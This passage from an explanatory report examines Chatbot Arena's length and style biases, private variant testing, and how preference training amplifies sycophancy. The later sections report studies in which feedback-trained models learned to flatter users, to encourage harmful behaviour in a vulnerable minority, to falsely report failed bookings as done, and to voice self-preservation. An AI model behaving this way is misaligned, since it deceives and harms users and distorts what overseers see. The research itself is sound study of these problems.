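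LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that longer answers may also be better, using a reasoning question as an example. An answer that explains its steps is longer and probably also better, but the regression measures quality only through votes. Voters who like long answers for their own sake could produce the same votes, and the same length weight of 0.249, as voters who don't care about length but like complete explanations, which happen to run long. Subtracting the length effect would correct a bias in the first case, but in the second it would lower the scores of models for being thorough.

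Adjusting for waiting time raises the same problem. Even if voters don't value the wait itself, the adjustment can remove credit for the reasoning a model did during it. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second place to seventh. In head-to-head comparisons on difficult prompts, Claude models with extended reasoning did better than those without it.

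The two scores are more useful together than either is alone. If voters favour longer answers partly for their length and partly for their content, the uncontrolled score overrates long-winded models and the controlled score underrates them. A model that does well on both is a safe choice in this respect. For a company building a product, the controlled score is probably the better guide, because it is easy to instruct a model to use lists or keep answers short, but no instruction will supply knowledge that the model lacks. The uncontrolled score is closer to the experience of someone who just wants to use a chatbot, because they get its style as well as its content.

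An experiment could separate the effects of style and content far better than a regression on past votes. Researchers could show voters a plain and a formatted version of the same answer, with identical wording, and ask them to choose. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such an experiment could show whether formatting wins votes, but finding out whether it helps readers would require testing whether they understood more or solved their problem sooner.

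Another approach is to change how people vote. In SocialArena, Wang and colleagues required annotators to write the strengths and weaknesses of both replies, judge several aspects separately and cite specific content. They banned vague praise such as "clearer". The longer reply won only 51% of comparisons, against 72% in RSI Arena, and the median difference in length was three tokens. This looks like strong evidence that having to give reasons removes the preference for length.

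The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because almost everything else was different too. The models were playing characters in a scene and were told to keep dialogue to one to three sentences, so there was little room for padding and no formatting. A long speech would often have been out of character. The annotators were paid and trained, and the researchers discarded batches that failed review. Any of these differences could account for the result. To isolate the effect, someone would have to show the same ordinary chatbot answers to two random groups of Arena visitors and ask only one group to explain its votes.

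## How can a developer climb the leaderboard without a better model?

Developers cite their Arena rank when they launch a model, and The Next Web (2026) reports that AI labs consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. Fleisig and colleagues point out that rank also affects which model people use, how much publicity a company gets and whether investors fund it. Near the top, a few points decide who gets these benefits, and in November 2026 a lead of seven points was enough for first place. A developer can gain seven points by building a better model, but that is slow and more expensive than other methods.

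### Arena's customers

Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, launched in September 2025, offers AI labs and other companies detailed analyses of how visitors responded to their models, samples of the feedback, and agreed delivery times. Annualised revenue (a recent period's income scaled up to a full year) grew from $30 million around the end of 2025 to $100 million by June 2026.

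LMArena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised it. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a report by the financial news site HedgeCo.Net, puts the company's valuation at $3.1 billion by October.

This income is less secure than a subscription business's. According to Constantin, Arena's chief executive acknowledges that the income depends on use and does not recur automatically. Sacra, a market-research firm, explains that revenue rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts that customers run. Arena therefore earns more when labs test more models.

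That is a conflict of interest, like that of a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rates. When LMArena announced its first investors in 2025, it promised that commercial success would never undermine the community's trust. It later added that it would evaluate all public models by the same method, regardless of commercial interests. It has a good business reason to keep these promises, because few labs would pay for evaluations from a site whose ranking nobody believed.

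The conflict could influence Arena's rules even if nobody sells a place on the leaderboard. For example, a strict limit on how many unreleased models a lab may test might make the ranking fairer, but it would reduce what Arena can sell. The public can check some of Arena's work because the company publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. But the published data leave out battles with unreleased models, and most of the controversy concerns those battles.

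### Testing under code names

Fleisig and colleagues ran simulations on about 100,000 Arena votes and found that a developer could raise a model by up to 45 places by combining several kinds of manipulation. But the longest-running dispute about Arena is over a practice its rules allow.

A developer can enter an unreleased model in battles under a code name. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, Arena collects votes until the model's rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, unless the developer withdraws the model first. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model. Developers may test several variants this way. If they release one, its score can go on the leaderboard, while the others' scores stay private.

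Companies already test many versions of a model before a release, usually in private. LMArena argues that testing them in public gives ordinary users a say in which ones go ahead.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gave a much less favourable account in April 2025. Its lead author, Shivalika Singh, and several of her twelve co-authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and therefore a stake in the outcome, as the paper acknowledges. The study grew out of a complaint in November 2024, when Cohere asked Arena why one of its models appeared in so few battles. During the discussions, Cohere learned that some developers were testing several private variants.

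The researchers combined data on two million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Because Arena removes private models from the data it releases, they also ran 5,864 battles of their own between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

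These counts are approximate because they rely on each model correctly naming its maker. The period also included the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4, so 27 may be far above Meta's usual number. But even if the counts were off by several models, Meta's would still be much higher than that of a small company such as Reka, which had one.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring anyone. It argued that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and her colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before then and that its variants on the main leaderboard were part of their experiment.

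The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. The paper calls it an "unstated policy", while Arena points out that on 1 March 2024 it published rules for testing unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). Those rules apparently left open whether every developer could test multiple variants, because Arena promised in its response that a future version would explicitly allow this. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in 2025, does so. A small lab could have read in 2024 that private testing existed without realising that it could test dozens of variants at once.

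### The best of many variants

Testing many variants and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if no variant is better than the developer's usual work. Suppose the variants' measured scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of ten will score about 31 points (1.54 standard deviations) above the average, and the best of 27 about 40 points above it. For comparison, 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026. A developer whose typical variant is 20 points weaker than a rival's would on average finish 11 points ahead if it tested ten variants and the rival entered only one.

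Some of this gain is real and some is luck. A measured score is the score the variant would get with unlimited votes, plus an error that depends on which visitors happened to vote. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the errors one of σ, the real share of the winner's lead is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 16 and σ = 12, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 20, because 16² + 12² = 20². The real share is 256/400, or 64%. These values are illustrative, but a 12-point error is realistic for a short test, since it corresponds to a confidence interval of about ±24.

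| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| 27 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| 50 | 45 | 29 | 16 |

Further variants add less and less. Going from two to ten adds 20 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only five.

Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with variants that had an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text of their paper, but about 100 points from testing ten in a summary box. By the arithmetic above, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second one of about 65. Arena objected, correctly, that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the size of the gain followed from that choice. The simulation shows that selection raises scores, which neither side disputes.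 Estimating the gain on the real leaderboard would require knowing how widely real variants differ, and the researchers had no access to the scores of other companies' private variants.

Arena's estimate was much smaller, at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The leading model in mid-November 2026 had 4,273 votes and an interval of ± 10, so its standard error was about five points. Among 50 identical models with errors of that size, the top scorer would be about 11 points too high by luck alone. Arena's figure therefore seems to exclude the gain from choosing a variant that voters actually prefer. Singh and her colleagues consider that gain a distortion, but Arena doesn't. This disagreement explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

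The effect of luck on a model's score also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model gained 11 points by luck over its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would cut the error to about five or six points, and by 30,000 votes only about one point would remain. This correction works well for a ranking that people consult months later, but less well in launch week, when a high rank attracts the most attention. Before Arena changed its rules in 2025, it announced a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A model could therefore appear on the leaderboard with much of its lucky gain still in its score.

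### Two tests on the real leaderboard

Cohere also tried this on Arena itself. In March 2025 it submitted the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, under two names without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. Arena was right about the noise, since both scores had intervals of about ± 21 points, and two identical models tested this way would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the researchers' point still holds, because a developer who can discard the lower score and publish the higher one benefits from noise. With two entries, the advantage would average about six points.

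The second test used two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each did slightly better on different tests. On Arena they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. A gap of 38 points or more would appear by luck alone only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. This is a single pair of models, but it suggests that versions their developer considers about equally good can end up far apart on Arena.

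### Selecting for Arena's taste

Part of the gain is real, and Arena defends it. Arena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best models, and that any substantial rise in score has to come from a substantially better model. If visitors clearly prefer one of a company's ten candidates, releasing that one seems sensible.

The argument holds only to the extent that visitors prefer better answers. Late variants of one model have usually learned from the same text and differ mostly in post-training, so they probably differ less in knowledge than in length, tone and formatting. Since longer answers tend to win votes, a developer who picks the Arena winner may mostly be picking the variant that writes the longest answers. Style control would correct the public score for length, but not for tone or confidence.

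Singh and her colleagues similarly say that a lab often ends development with several candidates of roughly equal quality, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on Arena can settle which one it releases. Using Arena as a tie-breaker does little harm to any single release, but over many releases it would favour whatever visitors like at first sight, as in the cola example.

Whether this has happened depends on how private variants differed and why their developers chose one over another, which companies don't publish. A public list of every private score would help, and the paper recommended that Arena release one, but Arena still publishes scores only for models that become public.

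### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Private tests also give developers data. Each battle sends a real visitor's prompt to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep every prompt it receives. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

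Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8%. Arena also selected some models for battles far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%.

Arena responded that the paper credited open models with 8.8% of the data when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The published paper gives 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

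The two sides mostly agree about the facts of unequal sampling. Arena said that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, so that visitors get better answers. Reweighting the votes can correct the scores for this, but small labs still receive fewer prompts. A lab with a leading model gets more data, which may help it stay in the lead.

Retirement widens the gap. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models had dropped out, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Retired models' scores can also become outdated, because Arena's prompts change over time. For instance, the share of Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a retired model that was good at Russian could no longer benefit. Arena has kept a public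 list of retired models since June 2025.

### Training on Arena's prompts

The paper reports a gain of 112% from training on Arena data. To measure it, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere base model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The other examples came from Cohere's own mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and programming data.

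Each copy then answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of difficult requests that Arena's team had selected from visitors' prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The researchers also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
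|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard is a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that this result isn't reliable evidence about Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation among ordinary models doesn't guarantee that the two will agree about a model trained on data very similar to the test. The AI judge may reward features of the new answers that people would care less about, so the gain in human votes could be much smaller than 112%.

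It is also unclear whether the gain was overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test without getting better in general. Arena data consist of real requests to chatbots, so a model trained on them may become better at answering such requests, and a multiple-choice exam like MMLU wouldn't detect that. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to test the copies on everyday requests from outside Arena, with people as judges.

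Their data on repeated prompts give some independent reason for concern. Cohere's models received 197,217 single-turn conversations from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by about a fifth on average. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. So a developer that received last month's prompts already has part of next month's test, even though visitors keep writing new ones. But most prompts do not repeat, so a developer couldn't rise far by memorising answers to the ones that do.

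Arena shares this data to help developers improve their models, so they can use it without breaking any rule. A developer can also learn from the prompts without training on them directly, for example by noticing which topics are common and giving those topics more weight in its other training data.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. The launch announcement cited an Arena score of 1,417, which put Maverick in second place, but attributed it to an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. The Arena version wrote long, chatty answers with plenty of emoji, while the downloadable version's answers were much plainer.

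LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves. In the statement that Willison quotes, it said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where that version ranked 32nd.

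Meta said it experimented with many custom variants, and that this one was optimised for conversation and also did well on Arena. It denied training its models on test sets. Both statements can be true, but neither explains why Meta used one model's score to advertise another.

Luck can't explain a difference of thirty places. Visitors preferred the experimental version, and a chatbot built on it might have been popular. Meta had tested 27 private variants in the weeks before the launch, but the researchers couldn't see those variants' scores, so they couldn't tell how much of the final score came from tuning a model for conversation and how much from choosing the best of many attempts.

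The case is strong evidence that a developer can gain a great deal on Arena through post-training alone. As the tone adjustment suggested, cheerfulness probably earned the experimental version some votes. The case is weaker evidence that the gain was worthless, because Arena's data don't show whether the experimental version's answers were less accurate or less useful than the downloadable version's.

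### What Arena changed

Later in 2025, LMArena began to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. Arena's response had proposed removing the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The ten-model threshold was generous, since a developer with ten variants in the example above would have had an expected advantage of 31 points, 11 of them from luck, and no mark. Arena's 2026 policy drops the threshold, so the score of any model that was tested anonymously is now preliminary until it receives enough fresh votes after its release.

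The policy also addresses the problem Maverick exposed. A developer that wants a public score for a model available only on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. It must then release the model publicly within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, it comes off the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, the developer can't stop the test or keep a bad score off the leaderboard.

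Under these rules, Meta could not use a special chat version to obtain a lasting score for a different release. But private testing is largely unchanged. Developers can still test as many variants as Arena has room for and see all the scores, while the public sees scores only for released models. Only 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models can take part in up to 80%.

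The 2026 policy also lets the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A few sentences in this prompt can make the model's answers friendlier, more detailed or more likely to include lists. Companies often use such instructions in their own chatbots, so allowing them on Arena may make the test more realistic. But someone who builds a product on the same model may use different instructions and get noticeably different answers from the ones visitors voted for.

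## What does training on user preference do to a model?

Training on user preferences changes the model itself, unlike a system prompt, which changes the model's answers only while the developer keeps it in place. This training can turn a behaviour that voters like only slightly into one the model shows most of the time.

The process starts with the reward model. Write r(chosen) for the reward of the answer a person preferred and r(rejected) for the reward of the other one. Developers adjust the reward model until this loss, averaged over all comparisons, is as small as possible:

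loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))].

The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same reward. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Over many votes, the loss is smallest when the reward gap between two kinds of answer equals the logarithm of the odds in the votes. Suppose flattering answers win 55% of the votes against plain ones. The odds are 55 to 45, and ln(55/45) is about 0.20, so a reward model with enough data will give flattering answers about 0.20 points more.

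### From a slight preference to a habit

Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β × drift.

Drift is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if the model hasn't changed. The number β sets the price of drift. With a low β, the model can change a great deal for a small gain in reward. The best possible trade-off has a simple form:

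new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers and β is 0.1. The weight of the flattering answers grows by a factor of e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, from 0.10 to 0.74. The plain answers keep their weight of 0.90, so the flattering share rises from 10% to 45%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the share rises to 86%.

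Training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 55/45 a total of 1/β times, which is ten times if β is 0.1 and twenty times if it is 0.05. A single 55–45 vote is weak evidence, but ten such factors together multiply the odds by more than seven. The penalty eventually stops this. At β = 0.1, raising the share of flattering answers from 10% to 45% adds 0.07 to the average reward and 0.04 to the penalty, while flattering every time would add 0.18 to the reward and 0.23 to the penalty.

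Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot any further. In the best-of-N method, the chatbot writes N drafts and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters here, not the size of the gaps between them. If flattering drafts always scored slightly higher than otherwise equal drafts, a model that flatters in 10% of its drafts would send a flattering answer 81% of the time with 16 drafts.

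### Why more optimisation can make a model worse

Voters also have strong preferences, many of them sensible. Suppose half of the starting model's answers contain a useful detail, voters prefer such answers 75% of the time, and detail and flattery occur independently. Suppose also that the detail is worth one point to the user and flattery takes one point away.

| β | Answers with the detail | Flattering answers | Average value to the user |
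|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 75% | 12% | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 20% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 45% | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 86% | 0.14 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table, but the value to the user nearly doubles and then collapses. By β = 0.25 almost every answer contains the detail, so further training can improve little there and mostly adds flattery. This is overoptimisation, and it doesn't require a bad reward model, since the one in this example copies the voters perfectly.

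Real reward models also make mistakes of their own, especially on answers unlike the ones they learned from. The penalty on drift helps by keeping the chatbot's answers close to familiar ones. Collecting more votes also helps, but it doesn't correct for the voters' own taste for flattery.

The example assumes unlimited votes and perfect optimisation, whereas real reward models learn from limited data and developers stop training early. The values of β also mean little on their own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the more general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and three of their results qualify the example.

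Training changes how often a model agrees with a user's mistake in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the fraction of the starting model's answers that agree. A model that almost never agrees will therefore hardly change, whatever voters prefer. A majority of votes for agreement also doesn't guarantee that the reward model will score agreement higher. If agreeing answers win 55% of the votes in nine match-ups but only 10% in a tenth, the average of the log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward model will on average score correction higher. However, strong optimisation depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement spread even if correction has the higher average.

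### Do voters prefer answers that agree with them?

An assumed vote share of 55% is realistic, at least for agreement with the user. For an early test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset by Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or empathetic, and used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held equal. No single feature shifted an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, but truthful answers also won votes.

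When the researchers optimised against the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-N selection gave more truthful answers if the reward model was first given a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, so the ordinary reward model sometimes scored less truthful answers higher.

Agreement isn't always sycophancy, because sometimes the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In 12,759 Arena comparisons, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding those, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the votes.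 The share was also 59% in HH-RLHF but only 52% in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries.

Much of this preference was reasonable. On Arena, when users were right about a fact, they preferred agreeable answers by 14 percentage points. But the margin was 23 points when users made an invalid claim about morality or their relationships, where agreement is least desirable. In Community Alignment, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. These margins are not adjusted for other differences, so the agreeable answers may also have been longer or better written.

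The difference may come from who votes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Arena and thumbs ratings inside a product both work this way. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody has tested it by having the person who asked and a stranger judge the same answers.

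Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models directly. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, or objected to a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts as N grew, and less sycophantic on the others. Across all prompts, a version of the chatbot trained with reinforcement learning sided with mistaken users more often than the version without it.

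### Habits that come along with quality

A model can even pick up a habit that voters dislike. Votes don't include reasons, so training can reward any trait that good answers happen to share.

Hahm and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial case. They trained a small open-weight model, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter Qwen, to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time.

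The preference data was still heavily skewed. Only the chosen answer contained the keyword in 41% of the pairs, compared with 0.1% where only the rejected answer did. A survey of human judges showed a similar pattern. A reward model trained on these pairs gave the higher reward to the answer with the keyword in 77% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, had the same effect. Best-of-16 selection raised the share from 20% to 60%.

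Best-of-16 selection tripled the share of answers containing the keyword, from 11% to 33%, even when those answers were only slightly better than the others. The share didn't rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good. The same procedure also amplified populist slogans, a stated wish for self-preservation and praise for Nike.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link into the model, and they say it is an open question whether the problem arises naturally. Something like it probably does arise with answer length. Even if voters cared only about thoroughness, their votes would train a reward model to favour long answers, and the chatbot could then write long answers that aren't thorough.

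Existing remedies that suppressed the keyword also lost much of the improvement, because the good answers were the ones that contained it. Two reward models designed to resist such shortcuts held the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the resulting chatbots beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. A third design let the keyword spread to every answer and reached a win rate above 90%.

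### Learning which users to flatter

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations with a chatbot. A user who presses thumbs up is judging their own conversation, which often reveals what kind of person they are.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about problems such as addiction, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the behaviour. In another, the chatbot tried and failed to book a ticket, and users who learned of the failure tended to give a thumbs-down.

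Within a few rounds the chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and it claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% sensible answers.

The tilt formula shows why 2% can be enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt reveals that the user rewards encouragement, other users' tastes don't affect the answer. The change would barely show up in averages over all users. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with such users making up 2% of the total scored no worse than the original.

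Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the failure and began to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. GPT-4o-mini had more trouble spotting this behaviour.

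The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are old and small, though, and the users were played by language models, with instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The researchers concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users. A simulation can't show how often real users give such feedback, or how well a current company's filters would catch the results.

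### How much sycophancy comes from preferences?

Training on user preference does much less to a model than people usually assume, according to the strongest counter-evidence so far. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the average results for the three models, with higher figures meaning more sycophancy.

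| Test | Before post-training | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or fails to challenge someone seeking advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by another 12 points in the final stage, which used no preference data and rewarded answers that a program could check.

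The type of sycophancy matters too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models without any post-training already shifted towards an answer suggested by somebody in the prompt, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But when the user simply objected to an answer they had given, they mostly stuck to it. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than the model it came from. This conflicts with the first row of the table, where models without post-training gave in most often. Yang's team used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented reasons, so the two tests probably measure different things.

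These results rule out the simple account in which preference training turns a neutral model into a flatterer, but they don't rule out that user preferences contribute to flattery. Developers often take their fine-tuning examples from existing chatbots, and if those chatbots learned to flatter from votes, the new model could pick up the habit before its own preference training. The preference stage in an open research recipe may also have a much weaker effect than a company's repeated training on live user signals. And standard tests can miss behaviour that a model shows only to some users, as the results with simulated therapy patients showed.

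### Arena scores as a training signal

Developers can train on Arena's prompts and votes, as Cohere did in its experiment. They can also use the leaderboard itself to correct a reward model, as in *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). The paper found that popular reward models greatly overrated certain chatbots. The clearest case was a preference-trained version of Google's small Gemma 2 model, whose answers sometimes earned higher rewards than those of models that Arena's voters clearly preferred.

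The correction takes the gap in Arena score between the overrated model and a reference model, here GPT-4o-mini, and converts it into an expected win rate with the usual formula. Both models answer the same 20,000 prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The researchers then look for a single number Δ such that adding it to every score of the overrated model makes

average of 1 / (1 + e^−(overrated model's reward + Δ − reference model's reward))

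match the win rate expected from Arena. In this case Δ is negative. With the adjusted scores they decide again which answer in each pair counts as preferred, and they train the reward model further on the new pairs.

Correction raised the score of the best of the five reward models the researchers tested from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat section of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. A Qwen chatbot trained with the corrected reward model followed 74.5% of the instructions in a standard test, compared with 72.3% with the uncorrected one. Arena scores can therefore provide useful information for training, and a developer needs only the public leaderboard to use them.

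The correction also changed which styles the training pairs favoured. Before it, emoji appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones. Afterwards they appeared 0.6 times as often, and bold text went from a slight advantage to a slight disadvantage. This is probably because the overrated model used a lot of both, so marking down its answers also penalised those features. The penalty on emoji is still a bias, though a smaller one. The slight advantage of longer answers didn't change. The method also treats the judgements of Arena's voters as correct, so it cannot remove a preference that the voters have.

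Replacing voters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge to train a small Llama model on about 31,000 prompts from Arena and HH-RLHF. Claude Opus wrote the grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to these rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for models trained to rules that favoured the opposite values. The difference was only three points, even though the researchers had picked the 20 values most likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

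### What people gain, and what limits the drift

Developers train on preferences because people like the result. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. The researchers had trained one version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the pooled ratings of the original 1,500 participants, and a second version that also learned each person's taste. Participants then talked to both versions, as well as to the ordinary Llama model and one given a description of the user in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

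On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points and the personal version 5.8 points above the ordinary model. An AI grader scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained versions were more specific (by 0.46 points), but also more sycophantic (0.50) and more inclined to act like a friend (0.63). Their answers were also longer, which accounted for much of their advantage.

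With length held equal, one extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, one extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher, and one extra point of friendliness with a rating 1.1 points higher. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait suggests that specificity contributed about 2.2 points to the higher ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and friendliness 0.7. This calculation is rough, because the ratings are only correlated with the traits, but it fits the pattern in the earlier table, where moderate training on preferences brings both real improvement and some flattery. Although the pooled version was rated higher, people did not write more to it than to the ordinary model.

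A habit that grows from a slight bias in the reward is fairly easy to counter if the developer can detect it, because a small penalty also has an exponential effect. At β = 0.1, a second reward component that takes 0.1 points off flattering answers lowers their share from 45% to 23%. Taking off 0.3 points lowers it to 4%, well below the model's original 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty on agreement with false claims, just large enough to keep agreement at its original level, changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. In the flattery example, this penalty is 0.20 points, equal to the reward gap.

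The proof assumes a reliable way to tell when an answer endorses a false claim. Real detectors make mistakes, particularly when the user only implies the claim, and a chatbot trained against a detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. To address the problem earlier, in the preference labels, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data to include enough cases in which the user is wrong and the preferred answer disagrees. Their near-zero result for Community Alignment suggests that this could work, although they didn't train a model on the rebalanced data.

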